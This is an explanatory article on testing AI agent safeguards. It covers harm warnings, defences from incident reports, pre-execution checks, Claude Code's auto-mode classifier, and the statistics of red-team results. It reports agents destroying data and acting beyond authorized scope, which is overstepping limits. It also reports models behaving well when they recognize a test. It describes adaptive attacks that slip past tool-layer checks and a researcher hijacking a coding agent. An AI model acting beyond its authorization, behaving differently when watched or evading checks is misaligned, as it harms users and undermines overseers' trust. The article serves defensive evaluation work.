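The neutral note had almost no effect, so the warning must have worked because of its content. With the full warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 2.5 percent of sessions (1 of 40), compared with 58 percent when the note left out the consequence. The warning significantly reduced harm for all five models, but some still caused harm in more than half of their sessions.

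Repeating the rule left most of the harm in place. In the rebuilt incident, the agent destroys the data by running tests, which doesn't look like changing the live system. A reminder not to change that system is little help to an agent that doesn't connect the tests with it. The developer had a plausible reason to try the reminder, since Replit's agent broke a code freeze and a reminder should make the freeze harder to overlook. But if she had added only the reminder, she would have been relying on a mechanism that hardly worked.

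The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions from two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool result that revealed the hazard. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence but did not treat it as a risk.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model make that decision again, five times with the context unchanged and five times with each of several edits. They counted an edit as removing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note in the same place didn't. At least one edit met this test in 118 sessions. The most common causes were that the task asked for the harmful step or put pressure on the agent (63 sessions) and that the agent hadn't seen the hazard (53). Removing an attacker's text helped in only 13.

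In another 42 sessions, the agent kept choosing the harmful step even when the last thing it had read was a warning. All but five of these came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer using either model would need a mechanism that can stop the action.

Even for the other models, the experiment doesn't provide a finished safety mechanism, because the researchers already knew each hazard when they wrote the warning. The mail assistant's developer can warn about lost instructions because she has read about Yue's mailbox, but she can't warn about a hazard nobody has found. If she builds a detector to write the warnings, she will have to test how many hazards it misses and how often it interrupts harmless work.

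### Defences taken from the incident reports

Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the replications with defences, which they took from the incident reports or from the vendors' fixes. For 25 of these they wrote adaptive variants, which assume full knowledge of the defence and try to cause the same harm despite it. Adding up the results for the five models gives these totals:

| Kind of defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions with the adaptive variant |
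|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The adaptive variants brought the harm back mainly when the defense was a tool-layer check. In two replications, the check caught one form of the harmful action but missed another. In the first, it blocked pages that a website's robots.txt file lists as off limits to automated visitors. The researchers moved the data to a page that the file didn't list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In the second, the check scanned outgoing messages, but not their attachments, for account balances, so the researchers used a variant that requested the balances as a spreadsheet file.

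A tool-layer check can do better, depending on what it examines. In one incident, a tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description (a short code computed from the description that changes whenever the description does).

The totals can't show exactly how much each defence helped. The adaptive variants cover fewer replications than the first column, so part of the rise from 4 to 28 percent may come from the choice of incidents. The table also has no harm rates for the same replications without a defence. With the five models, 51 of the 108 replications caused no harm even without a defence, so a defence tested on those would appear fully effective even if it did nothing.

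The result for confirmation is the hardest to apply to real products. The simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for, whereas real people also click yes out of habit. None of the adaptive variants included an attempt to mislead this user, for example by describing a harmful action as routine. The evidence for data-flow tracking's zero is stronger, because that mechanism was also tested against adaptive variants and failed only with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

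Confirmation seemed to make GPT-5.6-luna complete many fewer tasks, but it didn't have this effect on the other four models. Those four finished 63 to 81 percent of their tasks with confirmation and 51 to 66 percent without any defence. Asking for approval is unlikely to make an agent more capable, so the tasks with confirmation were probably easier.

### Checking what a command does

Coding agents often run commands whose text doesn't show what they will do. A project cleanup command may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a script it calls. A check that reads only the command will miss the problem, whether the script's author made a mistake or meant harm.

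*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes CAPER, a mechanism that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. The agent works in an isolated container with no network access. CAPER saves the container's state, runs the command and writes a short report of the files changed, credentials read and connections attempted. An approver model then compares the report with the user's request. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

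The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin, a matched control with the same request and command but harmless code. The same approver model, given different information, produced these results:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
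| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Harm was lowest when the approver used predictions, but it also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins, so much of its apparent success came from blocking almost anything suspicious. When it used the observed effects instead, it could tell most dangerous commands from harmless ones.

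CAPER also reduced harm on SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, 407 of which contain no injected instructions. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 19.7 to 6.7 percent. With five approvers that judged only text, the share was between 14.8 and 18.8 percent.

Wu and colleagues designed both CAPER and the tasks with safe twins, and they ran each task only once. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER, for example by writing code that is harmless during the trial run and does its damage later. The method is also less suited to agents whose actions can't be undone. Restoring a folder is easy, but restoring a saved state can't recall a message the mail assistant has already sent.

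### What restrictions cost

A developer can also limit what the agent can do, which may prevent harm even if neither she nor the agent recognizes the hazard. But these limits can also interfere with ordinary work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference for 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with three runs of each task at three levels of restriction.

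At the first level, the agent had full administrator rights. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user. At the third, it was still an ordinary user but could reach only approved network addresses and write only to a small part of the file system. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agent had no advance notice of them, so it discovered a restriction only when an action failed.

All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy, but the size of these changes varied widely. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 percentage points, while its average cost per task rose by 167.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4 percent. A developer who chooses a model based on tests without restrictions could therefore pick the wrong one for a restricted system.

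Removing administrator rights can account for most of the drop in completed tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 71.9 percent of the tasks with administrator rights, 56.6 percent as an ordinary user and 53.9 percent under the strictest policy, which added limits on the network and file system.

Some of the failures weren't the agents' fault. Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible under the strictest policy, which could account for up to 7.9 points of an agent's loss. In another task, the automatic test checked for a detail that the task didn't require, so every solution failed under that policy. When Davidovich and colleagues corrected the test, the task's success rate rose from zero to 80.6 percent.

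They didn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented. To find out whether a restriction prevents enough harm to justify the useful work it blocks, the mail assistant's developer would have to run her ordinary tasks and her hazard scenarios under the same policy. Removing the right to delete mail, for example, would prevent a loss like Yue's, but it would also stop the assistant from deleting duplicates its user wanted gone.

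## One permission check under several tests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for new terminal sessions. Anthropic and outside researchers tested auto mode repeatedly in 2026 and published failure rates ranging from zero to 81 percent.

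### What reaches the classifier

The agent can read files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project this way, because the user can review those changes with version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to the user.

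In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, it may read a command that cancels a job without seeing whose job it is. A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

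### The classifier and people who click yes

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests behind that decision. The first checks whether the classifier does at least as well as the person it replaces.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The classifier then judged the same commands, and Anthropic's figures imply these totals:

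| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If they had checked everything it allowed, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

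The testers had little to lose because they were working in an environment built for the study. A developer might look harder at a command that would delete her own company's database. Claude Code's users seem able to pay attention, since they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent shows them but only 3 percent of its permission requests. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89 percent may not hold for a command that is dangerous only because the file it acts on belongs to someone else. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for this experiment.

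Someone who approves requests out of habit can reasonably believe that the classifier will stop obvious disasters far more often than she would. The experiment doesn't support that belief for someone who reads every command. In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for such a user, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

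Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

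This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurs in 10 of every 10,000 sessions in both modes, and the pipeline flags all of those. If it also flags 150 harmless sessions in manual mode and 390 in auto mode, the rates are 6.3 and 2.5 percent, even though the modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode and may choose differently for risky work, which could bias the comparison in either direction. The result fits the claim that auto mode reduces harm in practice, but it doesn't show that auto mode cuts an individual user's risk by more than half.

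### Finding, fixing and retesting

Neither comparison involved someone trying to get past the classifier. For that, Anthropic turned to Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. They followed a procedure that any developer of a safety mechanism could copy:

1. The testers look for attacks that the mechanism misses.
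2. They give the developer some of the successful attacks and keep a separate set to themselves.
3. The developer changes the mechanism.
4. The testers run the new version on the set that the developer has never seen.

Without the last step, the developer could write one narrow rule for each attack she had received, pass the retest, and still be vulnerable to variations of those attacks. Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more information about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public. A command to upload code may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, so this change might help with attacks that nobody has written yet.

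On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Over both sets together, the share of missed attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Because the combined rate includes attacks that Anthropic had seen, it could exaggerate the improvement. It probably doesn't exaggerate much. If the old version had also missed 12 percent of the held-out attacks, the new one would miss

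$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 88\% \approx 7.8\%$$

of them, which is close to the combined figure.

The report of newly missed attacks is useful because a developer who compares only the two totals can't tell a fix that closes five gaps from one that closes seven and opens two.

A user can therefore believe that the fix works against the kinds of attacks Anthropic saw. But the same testers supplied both sets, so the held-out attacks may resemble the shared ones more than attacks from other testers would. Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt to design attacks against the new version and doesn't report whether that version blocks harmless actions more often. It warns against taking 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use, because these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

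### No success in 720 attempts

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injections on Anthropic's behalf. It ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, in Claude Code version 2.1.205. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

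Auto mode can't explain much of this result, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already only 0.09 percent with the permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. A classifier that decided at random with even odds would have had a 25 percent chance of stopping both. Anthropic describes the evaluation as "a measurement of the underlying model", partly because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection instead of the one Anthropic supplies.

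The test is more informative about a competitor's permission check. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access to the computer, and 5.83 percent of the time when OpenAI's Auto-review checked its actions. The number of successful attacks fell from 137 to 42, a large enough drop to measure. Auto-review had much more to stop, so its higher final rate doesn't mean it is the worse check. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

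Trajectory Labs had optimized its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. The test therefore measured whether existing attacks transfer to newer models, not whether an attacker could succeed by adapting to those models and to auto mode. Attacks can fail to transfer to a model that has other weaknesses, as happened with Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's earlier competition.

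Later in August, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute an attacker's code in most of a handful of runs. He considered his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. He said Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called auto mode a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". His account is the only source for this reply, because Anthropic didn't answer *The Register*'s request for comment.

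The reply is much more modest than what Anthropic's staff had said before. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu telling an audience in July that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". When the August results came out, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

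Rehberger's result and the 720 failed attempts are compatible. Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks worked, while Rehberger measured how reliably one successful attack worked when he repeated it. His result requires only a single weakness, which the collection may not have tested. His attack may not even be a prompt injection, the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison first described it as one, but then agreed with a reader that the agent had never followed planted instructions.

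In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the attack and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Test suites usually count a wrongly blocked action as a loss of usefulness, but in these runs the block prolonged the harm.

Together, the two results are good evidence that recent Claude models resist ready-made injections, but they don't justify leaving the agent unattended where an attacker might target its user. Both Rehberger and Willison recommend running the agent in an isolated environment with restricted network access.

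### Requests that leave their limits unstated

The highest failure rates come from tests with no attacker. Anthropic had already found the weakness behind these failures in March. In its first evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. When it missed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

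The 17 percent miss rate also partly reflects a choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by employees. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4 percent but let more dangerous actions through.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness deliberately. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear stored files, many of them vague about which items the agent could touch. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with auto mode as it worked in April 2026. For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change, and they counted a miss whenever auto mode allowed an action that affected any other item.

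The agent attempted 142 such actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0 percent). But 51 of the 142 were file edits, which skip the classifier. The classifier allowed 64 of the 91 it checked (70.3 percent) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted actions. The agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with every check off.

The benchmark's design probably inflates the number of edits. Its jobs and stored files exist only as entries in local files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it changed the entries directly. Editing a local list wouldn't normally delete anything from a real storage service. But some projects control live systems through files, and edits to those files may go unchecked.

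*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models and Claude Code version 2.1.311. The classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54 percent) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37 percent). These counts include only actions that reached the classifier, so the 54 percent should be compared with the earlier 70.3 percent, not the 81.0 percent. The lower rate may not mean the classifier improved, because the newer agent proposed different actions.

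The classifier blocked 46 percent of the forbidden actions and 37 percent of the permitted ones. That difference could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the classifier could tell the two apart on these requests.

To find the reason, Yang and colleagues also tested the permission checks of two other coding agents, collecting 143 out-of-scope actions in all. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, some requests mention "the stale jobs" without the word "my", but the answer key permits only the user's own jobs. Ji and colleagues describe their key as a mechanical application of what each request says, but the later count shows that it usually relied on more than the request.

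The researchers added one sentence to each request stating which items the agent could change. With that sentence, Claude Code's classifier missed 2 of 24 instead of 16 on the same recorded actions, and its false blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent. When all three agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. A user's own instructions would probably help less.

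The original misses cannot be excused entirely. According to Anthropic, the classifier should treat anything the agent decides for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that action. By the same standard, approving the deletion of a colleague's files is a mistake even if nobody told the agent to leave them alone. This standard may also explain some of the false blocks, since the agent often had to work out for itself which items were permitted.

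Other evidence suggests that the user's words strongly influence what auto mode allows. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much freedom various defences leave to agents, prompted Claude Code to propose particular tool calls and recorded auto mode's decisions. When the same instruction appeared in the user's message instead of the agent's standing instructions, auto mode allowed every call.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the classifier's model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but this does not show better judgment, because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134.

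The classifier's decisions also vary from run to run. In three runs with identical requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. This variation could also affect Apollo Research's retest, since an unchanged classifier might have caught some of the missed attacks on a second try. Running the old version twice would show how much of the improvement came from the fix.

### Why the figures can all be true

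The tests used different versions and counted failures out of different totals:

| Test | Version or period | Failures counted among | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers' commands | Published August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Real sessions | May–June 2026 | Flagged sessions in auto mode | 2.4% |
| Apollo Research | After the fix | Invented attacks, partly held out | 7% |
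| Trajectory Labs | 2.1.205 | Injection attempts | 0% |
| Ji and colleagues | April 2026 | Out-of-scope actions, including file edits | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2.1.311 | Out-of-scope actions that reached the classifier | 54% |

Even the name "auto mode" can refer to different mechanisms. Wu and colleagues compared CAPER, which runs a command before deciding whether to keep its effects, with auto mode in version 2.1.288. They kept Anthropic's rules but used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a third company's model as the agent, so their result for auto mode applies to that combination and not to the product as Anthropic sells it.

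Some of the rates also describe different stages of the same event. When every dangerous action has to pass the classifier,

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] = \Pr[\text{agent attempts it}] \times \Pr[\text{classifier allows it} \mid \text{attempt}].$$

Trajectory Labs measured the left-hand side. The experiment with paid testers, the Apollo attacks and the November test measured only the last factor, because each began with a dangerous action that the classifier had to judge. The harm rate can stay near zero even if the classifier misses half of such actions, as long as the agent rarely attempts them. If the agent's model changes and attempts become more common, the same classifier will let more harm through.

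The last factor also depends on which dangerous actions a test contains. If a share $w_k$ of them belongs to kind $k$, and the mechanism misses a share $m_k$ of that kind, the overall miss rate is $\sum_k w_k m_k$. For the April test, with file edits as one kind and everything else as the other, this gives

$$\frac{51}{142} \times 100\% + \frac{91}{142} \times 70.3\% \approx 81.0\%.$$

A user could make a rough estimate for her own work in the same way. Suppose 80 percent of the dangerous actions her agent attempts are obvious, with the 11 percent miss rate from the experiment, and the other 20 percent come from vague requests, with the 54 percent rate from November. The classifier would then miss about 20 percent overall. She can control how she words her requests, and if she stated the limits in every one and the second rate fell to 8 percent, the classifier would miss about 10 percent.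 The mix is invented and the two rates come from different versions, so only the direction of the change is informative.

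## What a result supports beyond the suite

Suppose the mail assistant's developer claims that her filter stops every injection. One planted message that gets through refutes the claim if the scenario is valid, but even a thousand stopped messages don't prove it, because the next one may get through. If she claims instead that the filter misses fewer than 1 percent of injections, a single miss doesn't refute the claim, and a long run of passes supports it. How strongly the passes support it depends on how many independent tests she ran and how closely they resemble the injections the filter will face.

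### Zero failures in 720 attempts

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 injection attempts against Claude Code in auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance $p$ of success, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts would be $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

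For 720 attempts the bound is 0.42 percent, or about one success in 240, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true success rate of, say, 0.3 percent.

But the 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, run ten times each. If all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, nine of them add no information, and the bound for 72 attempts is 4.1 percent. The correct bound is probably between that and the bound for 720 independent attempts. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, the 720 attempts count as about 379 independent ones, and the bound is 0.8 percent. With a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 195, and the bound is 1.5 percent.

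The developer can't estimate the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario from a result with no failures, because every outcome is the same. She needs runs that include some failures, such as runs of the same scenarios with the mechanism switched off. If she has the budget for 720 runs, she can get a tighter bound by writing more scenarios and repeating each one less often.

Published results often omit information needed for this calculation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is the one that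 matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. That is a big improvement, but how low a failure rate the zero supports depends on the number of runs. With no failures in 50 independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 5.8 percent; with none in 1,000, it is 0.3 percent. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

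Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator. Two Stanford researchers made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about GPT-6 Astra's card, which doesn't give the number of test items for an internal benchmark of false statements.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

An upper bound shows which rates remain plausible, but not how much more confident the developer should be. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is an unacceptable $p$. Under the other, it is an acceptable $rp$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. If $n$ independent tests find no harm, the developer should multiply the odds that the rate is unacceptable by

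$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose the mail filter leaks in either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of attacks, and she sees no leak in 520 tests. Then $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073, and the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the odds hardly change, because a clean result is likely under both hypotheses when harm is this rare.

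Turning the formula around gives the number of clean tests she needs. To reduce the odds by a factor of $1/\tau$, she needs

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{p(1-r)}.$$

These are Kaur's figures for telling a harm rate from one half as large:

| Reduction in the odds | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
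| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far she should reduce the odds that the filter is unsafe depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. If releasing an unsafe filter is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and she starts from even odds, she needs to reduce them by a factor of 100. For a rate of 1 percent, that takes 915 clean tests, which she can run.

For rare disasters, a developer needs evidence beyond a clean test result. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as the most that anyone could reasonably run. At that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds of a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. One option is to count something more common than the harm itself, such as runs in which the assistant drafts a message containing the contract price, whether or not it sends the message. The developer would then have to show that fewer drafts mean fewer leaks.

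Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. When she compares true failure rates of 1 and 0.5 percent over 520 tests, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is consistent with the asymmetry between passes and failures, because one failure also favours the lower rate here, though less strongly than no failures would. She would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. When the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, one failure does count against the filter, and it provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

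All of this concerns how often harm occurs. One reproducible failure is practically enough to show that the filter can fail at all, but a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

### What an unsuccessful attacker proves

The same reasoning applies to adaptive attacks, but the unit is different. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one after seeing the last, has run one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start again with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of her method is counting each message as a separate trial.

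The output filter written in ordinary code leaked nothing in six further runs of 500 rounds each. These runs count as only six trials, however many messages they contained. By the formula for zero failures, the chance that another such run causes a leak could be as high as 39 percent. Anyone can read the filter's code, which is a better reason to trust it than these results.

A failed attack campaign is informative only if the campaign would have been much more likely to succeed against a weak safety mechanism than a strong one. Suppose a campaign breaks weak filters 90 percent of the time and strong ones 10 percent of the time. One failure then divides the odds that the filter is weak by $(1-0.1)/(1-0.9) = 9$. If the campaign instead breaks strong filters 85 percent of the time, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. The success rate against weak filters is 90 percent in both cases, so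 that rate alone doesn't show how informative a failure is.

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The developer can estimate the 90 percent rate by attacking a filter that others have already broken. To estimate the other rate, she needs a filter she knows to be good, but whether a filter is good is usually what she is trying to find out. Kaur suggests using an upper bound where no estimate exists, which may understate the strength of the evidence but won't overstate it.

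### Attackers don't draw at random

The 0.4 percent and 4 percent bounds for the 720 attempts apply only to the kinds of attack that the suite sampled. If there are 10,000 ways to word an injection and 20 of them defeat the filter, a random sample of 720 has about a 24 percent chance of missing all 20. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.42 percent, which is correct because the true share is 0.2 percent. But an attacker who finds one of the 20 will send it to everybody and succeed every time.

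Sampling is also a problem for accidental failures, where no attacker is searching for weaknesses. If an agent fails only on one kind of task, which users request daily but the suite almost never includes, a clean result places no limit on the failure rate in use. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known collections of harmful prompts with that of 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard scale of text similarity, prompts in the collections scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries.

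That shows only that the collections don't resemble ordinary use, and their designers never meant them to. They might still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

A developer can find out which parts of a safety mechanism a suite tests by switching them off one at a time. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, did this with a tool-layer check that compares each proposed action with 170 rules. One component checks for harmful sequences of actions, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and uploading it. Switching it off did not change any accuracy score on either of two suites, with 300 and 630 scenarios, because every scenario consists of a single action. The scores therefore provide no evidence about whether that component works.

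Another component decodes disguised commands. Removing it left the score on the 300 scenarios at 95.0 percent, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through on the 630 scenarios from 6.4 to 15.7 percent. Someone who tested only on the 300 might have concluded that the component was useless and deleted it.

### Tuning to the suite

AgentTrust also shows how a test loses its value when the developer learns from it. Yang wrote the 630 scenarios after freezing the rules, to test whether the rules worked only for the original 300. When a scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The resulting accuracy was 96.7 percent, which Yang says isn't a result on unseen cases. A reader judging how AgentTrust would handle new commands would want the score from the first run, before Yang added any rules.

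The 300 original scenarios guided the development of the rules from the start. An early version with 22 rules scored 44.3 percent on them, and one with 68 rules scored 94.0 percent. Some of that gain must extend beyond the suite, since a set of 22 rules misses many obvious dangers, but these scores can't measure how much.

Four more rules match made-up web addresses from the test scenarios, such as evil.com. They raise the score from 95.0 to 97.0 percent but would not help against a real attacker. Yang leaves them out of the product and treats 95.0 percent as the main result.

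A developer can also tune to a suite without writing any rules. Suppose she tries ten versions of her filter on the same 200 unseen messages, and all ten have a true miss rate of 6 percent. By chance alone, the best-scoring version will appear to miss about 3.4 percent. Researchers interviewed by Fortune described a related practice, companies rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score, though in the case of GPT-6 Astra this is only a suspicion.

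Testers should run new scenarios once and record the score before adding them to the development set. The new scenarios should also come from a different source. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker model that had not been used to create training data. This guards against a high score from a model that has only learned one attacker's habits. Kaur goes further and proposes that independent bodies hold test sets that no developer can see.

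### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave well in a test because it detects that the scenario is a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of such detection in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, most often when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called the finding an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic.

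The problem persists in more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated.

Suppose an agent shows no failures in 720 otherwise independent runs, but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 13 percent of the runs, only about 626 are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises slightly, from 0.42 to 0.48 percent. If it recognizes 90 percent, 72 are informative and the bound is 4.1 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the test gives no bound.

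Researchers cannot directly observe how often a model recognizes a test. They count the cases in which it writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but a model can recognize a test without writing so. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the drop could mean either that the newer model recognized fewer tests or that it mentioned them less.

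This risk is greatest when the protection is the agent's own restraint, and smaller when it comes from outside the agent. A credential without deletion rights works the same way in a test as in use. A developer can test a permission check by feeding it recorded dangerous actions, even if the agent wouldn't propose them during a test.

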